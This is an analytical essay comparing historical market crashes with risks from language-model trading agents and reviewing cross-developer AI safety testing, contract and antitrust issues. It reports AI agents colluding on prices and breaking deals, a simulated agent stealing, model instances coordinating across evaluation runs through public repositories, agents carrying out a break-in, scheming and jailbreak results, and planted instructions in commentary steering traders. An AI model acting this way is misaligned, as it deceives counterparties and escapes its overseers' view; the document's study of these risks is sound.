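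The program then kept selling until 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising. If it completed its order, it sold about 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes, more than twice its earlier pace. It followed the same rule throughout, but it contributed to a crash before the pause and did no visible harm afterward, because its effect depended on whether others were willing to buy.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) summarises the argument that a single trader, Navinder Sarao, triggered the 2010 crash by "spoofing" and made $900,000 that day. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. Large false orders to sell make it look as if prices are about to fall, so programs that read the list of waiting orders lower their own prices or stop buying.

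Both explanations could be partly right. False orders may have helped drive away the buyers that the program's real selling needed. But Sarao's $900,000 profit is a poor measure of how far his orders moved a market that lost $1 trillion in value. Daly instead blamed one badly timed trade that anyone could have made. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", which fits the figures best, since neither the program nor Sarao could have moved prices so far without the reactions of other traders.

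### Alike and unlike programs compared

| | 1987 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the traders shared | A selling rule | Holdings, data and risk software | A market, whose prices and volume each program read differently |
| Warning signs | Insured assets quadrupled within a year; a backlog of sales built up over a weekend | Shrinking profits, growing funds and heavier borrowing, mostly out of public view | Fewer buy orders in the course of one afternoon |
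| Who could have tested for it | Each insurer, for its own clients; an authority, for all of them | Lenders, for the funds they served; an authority, for all of them | The exchange, with programs from many firms |
| What ended it | Federal Reserve support and share buybacks; the halt helped only briefly | The selling ran out, and new buyers may have arrived | A five-second pause |

When traders are alike, adding up their positions shows much of the danger. A portfolio insurer in 1987 could have used its formula and the value of its clients' stocks to calculate how much it would sell as prices fell, then compared that with what the market could absorb. Nobody had the total for all insurers before the crash, but the Task Force worked it out within two months. In 2007 the total was harder to calculate because the funds kept their positions secret, and Khandani and Lo doubt that anyone could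 map the connections between funds without more regulatory oversight.

Such a sum would not have predicted the flash crash. The selling order was worth about a fifteenth of the smallest estimate for portfolio insurance, and the danger came from a feedback loop between the order's selling rule and the fast traders' behavior. Somebody would have had to run the programs together in a thin market to find the loop in advance. A futures exchange could build such a test, but the programs belonged to separate firms, and part of the crash happened on stock exchanges it did not run.

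The pause worked better in 2010 than in 1987 because in 2010 it interrupted a loop between programs, while in 1987 it postponed sales that the portfolio insurers' formulas still required. Such a safeguard is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing which programs are present. The Presidential Task Force had recommended coordinated halts in 1988, and US exchanges began testing similar halts for individual shares after the flash crash.

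The line between alike and unlike traders is blurred in all three breaks. The portfolio insurers of 1987 started from the same rule, but arbitrageurs and traders who sold ahead of them spread the damage. The funds' losses in 2007 deepened when traders in quite different businesses withdrew their money. The high-frequency traders of 2010 all preferred to hold contracts only briefly, so they could pass them around but not absorb them. If some had been willing to hold contracts for an hour, the loop might have broken sooner.

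Ross, So and colleagues (2026) cite the flash crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting in step in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. That describes the fast traders but not the selling program, which worked on a different principle.

### Language models as traders

Ross and colleagues tested whether language models would trade alike. They showed seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions. A good trader buys when the price is below the value and sells when it is above. Ross and colleagues used a regression to remove this helpful part of each model's orders, then measured how closely the remainders matched between each pair of models.

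The remainders matched more closely when the two models scored higher on general tests unrelated to trading. Averaging many models cut the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to about 0.010. The formula for agents that fail together gives a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models reduces the variance little more than averaging two independent traders would. Models from different developers also share errors on test questions, and the overlap grows with accuracy there too.

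Sharing a developer made no significant difference to how similar two models were. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more developers does not address the main cause of the similarity. The evidence for this is thin. They list eight models, two from each of four developers, but used only seven, so at most three of the 21 pairs shared a developer. The pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them. The result for capability is stronger, but it also rests on seven models.

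The remainder can also include reasonable responses, not only errors. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the gap between price and value, so two capable models that both reacted sensibly to a trend or an analyst's opinion would count as similar. A firm could not tell from this number alone whether the similarity was harmful.

They therefore built a small market to see when it does harm. One share trades for 100 rounds. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. Some traders run on a language model and the others place random orders. After each round the price moves according to

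new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold)/N,

where N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly orders move the price. Each trader sees an estimate of the share's value.

With three different models, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. In another test, every trader read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed, all orders still pushed the price towards the true value. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

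| Model behind all the traders | Average gap between price and value, no commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Lite, then Flash) | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 42% |

The language-model traders made the same mistake. When the share's value jumped to 120 and its price was still near 100, they should have bought. They sold instead because, if the estimate of 120 was 25% to 30% too high, the share was worth only 92 to 96. Each additional language model repeated this mistake, whereas random traders made independent mistakes that partly cancelled out.

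So the same similarity helped when the information was right and hurt when it was wrong. The experiment is less informative about ordinary misinformation, because the false commentary told the traders to use the lower estimate, which made it more like an instruction planted in a news feed than a rumour a trader might weigh up. A deployer could defend against planted instructions by stopping its agent from following instructions in the text it reads. Giving the agent an independent estimate of value would also remove some of the shared error.

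The market tests also do not show that more capable models make a market riskier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst in both columns of the table, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Without false commentary, the ranking followed the size of the orders each model placed for a given gap. Gemini's were the largest, so it closed the gap fastest. In a real market, large orders can overshoot, so trading this way could be a fault.

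Ross and colleagues put only one language model in each market, so they did not test whether a mixture would have done better. Their theory partly answers that question. It divides the remainder into three parts, which come from a model's training, circumstances all traders share, and factors specific to each trader. In this theory, mixing models removes the first part when traders from different families are compared, but not the second. False news that reaches everyone belongs to the second part, as did the falling prices that all the insurers' formulas responded to in 1987.

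Borrowing did much to spread the losses in 2007, but the experiments included no borrowing, no lenders and only one stock. A simulated trader that is wrong can wait for the price to recover, while a real fund that has borrowed may have to sell first. Similar language-model traders using borrowed money could therefore do more damage than the experiments suggest.

### What supervisors and their advisers have proposed

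Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised a similar concern in a December 2025 report. Ross and colleagues cite the report for its warning that institutions adopting similar models for trading and risk management may come to behave alike and become harder to supervise.

Nagaraj and Lee, the Federal Reserve economists, argue in their own names that supervisors should limit how far institutions depend on any single AI model before trouble starts. They assume that no review can catch an irreversible action in time, so in their analysis monitoring and emergency stops cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm. They add that a shared model attracts attackers because one successful attack works on every agent that uses it. The potential gain therefore grows with the number of agents, while the effort required may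 stay the same.

The market breaks support part of this argument. The five-second pause could end the 2010 flash crash because the price falls were reversible. In 1987 the more serious threat was the possible failure of a large investment bank or a clearinghouse, which guarantees that both sides of a trade will pay. The halt in futures trading did nothing about that threat, so the Federal Reserve had to reassure the banks.

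Limits on dependence would have helped less in 2007, when separate firms with their own programs had arrived at the same positions. If Ross and colleagues are right that capable models trade alike whoever made them, requiring banks to use several developers could leave much of the risk in place. They propose that supervisors directly measure how similarly the models in use behave, alongside tests of each model, and consider requiring firms to disclose which models they rely on. They also point out that each firm will prefer the most capable model available, even if the market would be safer with more variety. The hedge funds of 2007 faced the same problem with borrowing, since any fund that borrowed less than its rivals would have fallen behind them.

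## Testing one developer's agents against another's

Several firms would have had to run their trading programs together to find the feedback loop behind the 2010 flash crash before it happened. OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing AI developers, took a small step toward this kind of joint testing in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models.

### The exchange of 2025

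OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, and the two companies published their results at the same time in late August.

OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API, which any customer can use to send requests to a model. Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these would have interfered with the tests. Neither company changed the models themselves.

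OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were the best at following a deployer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, both kept a secret password every time, as o3 did.
- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models resisted them less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Invented facts.** The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more.
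- **Scheming.** Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning than without it.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every model except o3 was also sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed too readily with users.

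Tests that a company builds for its own models do not work as well on a rival's. People wrote some of OpenAI's hostile prompts while attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them to the others, so the prompts may have missed weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI also left out one group of tests because the two companies structure instructions differently, and in one jailbreak scenario Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. A test that puts both companies' agents together would have all these problems and would also need an environment that favours neither agent.

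OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and shared the results, which OpenAI calls a joint evaluation. In the stricter sense, a joint evaluation also runs agents from several organisations together. The companies examined the models one at a time, and neither studied how a Claude agent and a GPT agent would behave together. Anthropic's description on its *Alignment Science Blog*, "simultaneous alignment assessments", is more accurate.

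### A second agreement that the companies dropped

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had API access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

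*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them, and it is still unknown why. Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests two likely reasons. A rival testing a model would learn where it fails, which a company would normally protect as a trade secret. The rival could also use the model's answers for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Both guesses are plausible, but the ban on keeping data seems designed to prevent distillation, so the lawyers may have thought they had already dealt with that risk.

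### Contract terms

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, the same month the companies published their results. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models without Anthropic's express approval.

The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive topics such as self-harm. After Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access, OpenAI said that such comparisons are standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.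 Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Techzine reports that both companies described the cut-off as unrelated to their exchange.

The exception should cover a test that puts a Claude agent and a GPT agent in the same market. But OpenAI says its purposes were always benchmarking and safety, so what the exception covers depends on how Anthropic interprets a competitor's motives. A company planning a long series of group tests can't be sure it will keep its access until the end.

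Anthropic's terms probably interfere more with fixing problems than with testing for them. Suppose OpenAI found that Claude agents kept cheating its own agent. An obvious fix would be to train its agent in thousands of games against Claude, but that would use Claude to train a competing model, which requires Anthropic's approval.

### Secrecy

The agreement proposed in 2026 would have left out unreleased models, which can also do harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in while running on a model that no competitor could have bought access to.

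Outside evaluators may see more, but they can't always publish what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what such evaluators publish because the findings could reveal trade secrets. Such control is a greater problem for tests of interaction, because the results concern at least two companies. If each company could remove whatever revealed too much about its own model, the published account might not explain how a failure happened.

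### Models that change during testing

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, a few weeks before it published the results of the exchange. The results therefore covered the models that had run ChatGPT at the time of the tests, but not GPT-5.

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its model sycophantic, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. A more agreeable agent would presumably accept worse terms from a seller's agent, so test results could differ before, during and after such an update. A model update may explain why the results for one market in Lee's pricing experiment changed sharply from one day to the next. Testers can repeat a few reference runs at intervals to check whether the models have changed.

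### What deployers keep to themselves

Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that negotiates for server hardware in an online marketplace. Its owner authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance prolongs the negotiation for days, during which the owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

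A developer that had both agents' models could run this negotiation thousands of times without finding the fault, because it lies in how the buyer connected the agent to its permissions system. The fault also appears only if the negotiation lasts long enough for the owner to change the limit, so a short test with standard tools would miss it.

Deployers also have good reasons to hide these details from each other. For example, a realistic test needs the buyer's spending limit, but the buyer wouldn't want the seller to know it. If both sides trusted the marketplace's operator, it could run the test with their settings without showing either side the other's. Memory is even harder to share, because it can contain customers' private data and changes with every conversation.

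### Competition law

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) and other outlets. OpenAI considered that this cooperation needed no exemption, and Lehane compared it to the airline industry, where competitors have long helped each other with safety, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026).

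On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the provision also at issue in the RealPage case. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no internal documents. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

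The plaintiffs object to an alleged pact to slow down. Two companies can test each other's models without making such a pact, but a joint test could easily lead to one. If two developers found that their agents fixed prices together, the responsible next step might be for both to delay release until they had solved the problem, which would look much more like the alleged pact. Sharing confidential details could itself be risky, since the Justice Department treated landlords' exchange of private data through RealPage as unlawful. The lawsuit may also discourage companies from asking for legal protection, because the plaintiffs used the request against them.

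The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three developers are exploring a body to set safety standards, modelled on the organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could host joint tests, but it may face a similar legal challenge, because the plaintiffs stress that no government agency required the companies to cooperate.

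### Counting the combinations

Even with full cooperation, there would be a great many combinations to test. Suppose that five developers each have four model versions in use and that each version runs in three harnesses. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 kinds of agent. An agent can meet another of its own kind, so the number of different groups of n agents drawn from k kinds is

k(k + 1)(k + 2) … (k + n − 1) / n!

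where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| What to test | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 60 kinds | 60 × 61 / 2 | 1,830 |
| Groups of three from 60 kinds | 60 × 61 × 62 / 6 | 37,820 |
| Groups of ten from 60 kinds | 60 × 61 × … × 69 / 10! | about 340 billion |
| Groups of ten from only four models | 4 × 5 × … × 13 / 10! | 286 |

The last row shows only how many agents run on each model. It leaves out which agent has which role, though that would matter in a simulated town like the one in Emergence World.

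A developer working alone has 12 of the 60 kinds, which make 78 pairs and 364 groups of three. If each of the five developers tested only its own agents, together they could cover 390 of the 1,830 pairs (21%) but only 1,820 of the 37,820 groups of three (5%). The share that a developer can test with only its own agents shrinks as the groups get larger.

Testing also has to be repeated when a developer replaces a version. Each replacement makes three of the 60 kinds new, so 177 pairs need fresh tests.

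Each combination needs several long runs. In Vending-Bench 2, a test in which an agent manages a vending business, a model's score is the average of five runs, each lasting a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. At five such runs each, the 1,830 pairs would take 9,150 simulated years and the groups of three would take 189,100. Testers can run many of these at once, so money is a tighter limit than time. Cost led Emergence AI to choose smaller models.

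### How to test fewer combinations

A tester can check whether harmful combinations are common by trying a random sample. If a share q of combinations is harmful and the tester picks m at random, the chance of missing every harmful one is about (1 − q)ᵐ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester needs 59 combinations if 5% are harmful and 299 if 1% are. These numbers are the same whether there are 37,820 combinations or 340 billion.

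The calculation assumes that a harmful combination fails every time. If it fails only half the time, a tester who runs each combination once needs to test about twice as many combinations. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is hard to guarantee with capable agents. The UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, as Anderson recounts.

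Random sampling will usually miss a single disastrous combination, so a tester should also choose partners deliberately, for example by starting with the agents that people use most. If six of the 60 kinds make up 80% of the agents in use, and agents meet at random, the 21 possible pairs among those six, including pairs of the same kind, cover 64% of encounters between two agents. The 56 possible groups of three, again allowing repeats, cover 51% of encounters among three.

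Another way is to sort agents by how they behave and test one of each type. This works only if the types reflect how agents treat others. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers colluded much more alongside Gemini than alongside Claude, even though markets with only Claude sellers and markets with only Gemini sellers were about equally collusive. A tester who had seen only the single-model markets might have used one model to stand in for both Claude and Gemini.

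Testing agents in large groups can also cover many pairs at once. A run with ten different kinds of agent contains 45 pairs, so about 40 runs could in theory include nearly all the pairs among 60 kinds. The tester would have to work out which agents caused any failure, for instance by removing half of them and running the test again. Some failures might also stay hidden, because the other eight agents could prevent a conflict that two agents would have on their own.

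Testers can also run fewer tests when varying the proportions of two models. Ten agents on two models can be mixed in 11 ways. If harm only becomes more likely as one model's share grows, a tester can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, finding the tipping point in at most four steps. With four sellers and four models there are 35 mixtures, of which Lee tested 11. None of the 11 had three sellers on one model and the fourth on another, which would show most directly how much one seller on a different model matters.

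These methods make it practical to estimate how often mixtures of known agents go wrong, but they can't sample agents the tester doesn't know about or settings that deployers keep secret.

### Three levels of shared rules

The amount of this testing anyone can do depends on who controls the agents, which differs across the three tiers of shared rules that Reid and colleagues describe in their study for Australia's AI Safety Institute.

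| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trusting another agent | Who could test the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which deploys every agent | Its origin | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform for its members | The shared rules and whoever enforces them | The members, if they cooperate |
| Open environments | No central authority | Whatever the agent can verify, if anything | Nobody |

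An organisation moves to a higher tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, not by making them more capable. It can also move by accident. For example, a customer might give a company's support agent a web address, and the agent might follow it to a service outside the company's control. The agent is then in an open environment, although the company designed and tested it for a closed one.

In the first tier, the difficulty is mainly technical, because one organisation can run everything. In the second, Reid and colleagues identify a "joint evaluation gap". No member can evaluate the whole system alone, because it can't inspect the other members' agents or run them in its own test environment. They propose that the shared rules require members to test their agents together in an isolated copy of the real environment and share the results.

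Where members have no shared test environment, or don't yet know whom they will meet, Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation build a range of plausible partners to test against, which could be other instances of its own agent. They rate this below joint testing because the results depend heavily on the organisation's assumptions about how other agents are built and configured. Some failures, such as deceptive bargaining, appear only when the parties' goals really conflict. A tester who writes the instructions for both sides may make the opponent more reasonable than a real one would be.

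Simulated partners vary in how much they miss. In the games that Hayler and colleagues ran, a model's results with its own programs predicted its results with unfamiliar partners well in one case but were badly misleading in another. An organisation should come closer to a joint test if it builds its test partners from several developers' models, with varied instructions, than if it uses only copies of one model.

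In open environments, even a joint test has no fixed list of participants. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker, have testers play that part, and strictly limit what their own agents can do. Such testing is a search for the worst case and gives little idea of how often ordinary encounters go wrong. The tools available to agents also change. Reid and colleagues cite figures from the UK's institute showing that the share of servers offering tools to agents that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent tested with one set of public tools may soon be using different ones that other companies' agents wrote.

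### Rented rivals in a vending market

Testers do not always need the developers' cooperation, because they can pay to use rival models, as Emergence AI and Lee did. The safety-testing company Andon Labs does this in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents on different models run competing vending machines. In a test reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, competed for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms.

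The agents started to coordinate prices once they learned their vending machines would compete on the same busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that agents misbehave more in the Arena than when an agent runs a business without rivals, which is a good reason to test agents together. The article also notes that the models knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated it as a game in which bluffing was fair. They might behave better with real customers, or worse if real money tempted them more.

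Paid access still leaves some things out:

| What the tester might want | Available to a paying rival? |
|---|---|
| A model that is on sale | Yes, as long as the seller allows it |
| The developer's own harness | Sometimes; Anthropic said OpenAI staff had used its coding tools |
| A model with external safeguards relaxed | Only by agreement, as in 2025 |
| An unreleased model | No, and the agreement proposed in 2026 also excluded these |
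| A deployer's instructions, tools and memory | Only if the deployer shares them |
| The weights of a closed model | No |

A tester can observe how two agents behave in a market without access to their weights. Leaving the external safeguards on can make the test more realistic, because deployed agents will normally have them too. Relaxing the safeguards is more useful for finding out what a model might do if they failed.

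The deployers' part is harder to replace. Andon Labs tested three models in a market whose rules it wrote, with instructions it chose. The experiment by Fish and colleagues showed that a few sentences in the prompt can change prices considerably. A tester can vary the instructions and tools, which would at least show whether a result depends on details that deployers keep secret.

### Changing the other agent

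A developer that rents access to a competitor's agent can observe it but not retrain it. Anthropic could stop Claude from lying and forming cartels in the Arena by changing how it trains Claude. But if Anthropic disliked GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of proposing a minimum price and then undercutting it, it could only tell OpenAI or prepare Claude for that behavior.

How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. Collusion needs several willing participants, so a developer that trains its agent to refuse price agreements can weaken a cartel on its own, or end it if the market has only two sellers. But that developer's training doesn't stop other developers' agents from harming its agent. In Emergence World's mixed town, better training of Claude might have stopped the Claude agent Kade from stealing in revenge, but it wouldn't have stopped the Gemini agent Flora from burning down Kade's home.

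A developer may not fix a problem that a competitor reports to it. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that GPT-5 had already improved in areas such as sycophancy. There is no sign that the exchange changed OpenAI's plans. A warning can also create a legal risk for the company that receives it. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk's view that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned it of a problem. That risk gives a company a strong reason to act on a warning, but also a reason to avoid any arrangement that might produce one. Ehsan therefore expects testing between competitors to last only if a rule requires all of them to take part.

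The operator of a shared service can reduce some harm without changing anyone's agent. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could require both agents to confirm the terms before a deal and add a cooling-off period in which a person can cancel it. Confirmation could have stopped the purchase that broke the $10,000 limit if the buyer's system had checked the limit again, and a cooling-off period could have stopped it if the system's owner had noticed in time. Neither measure requires the marketplace to know which models the agents run on.
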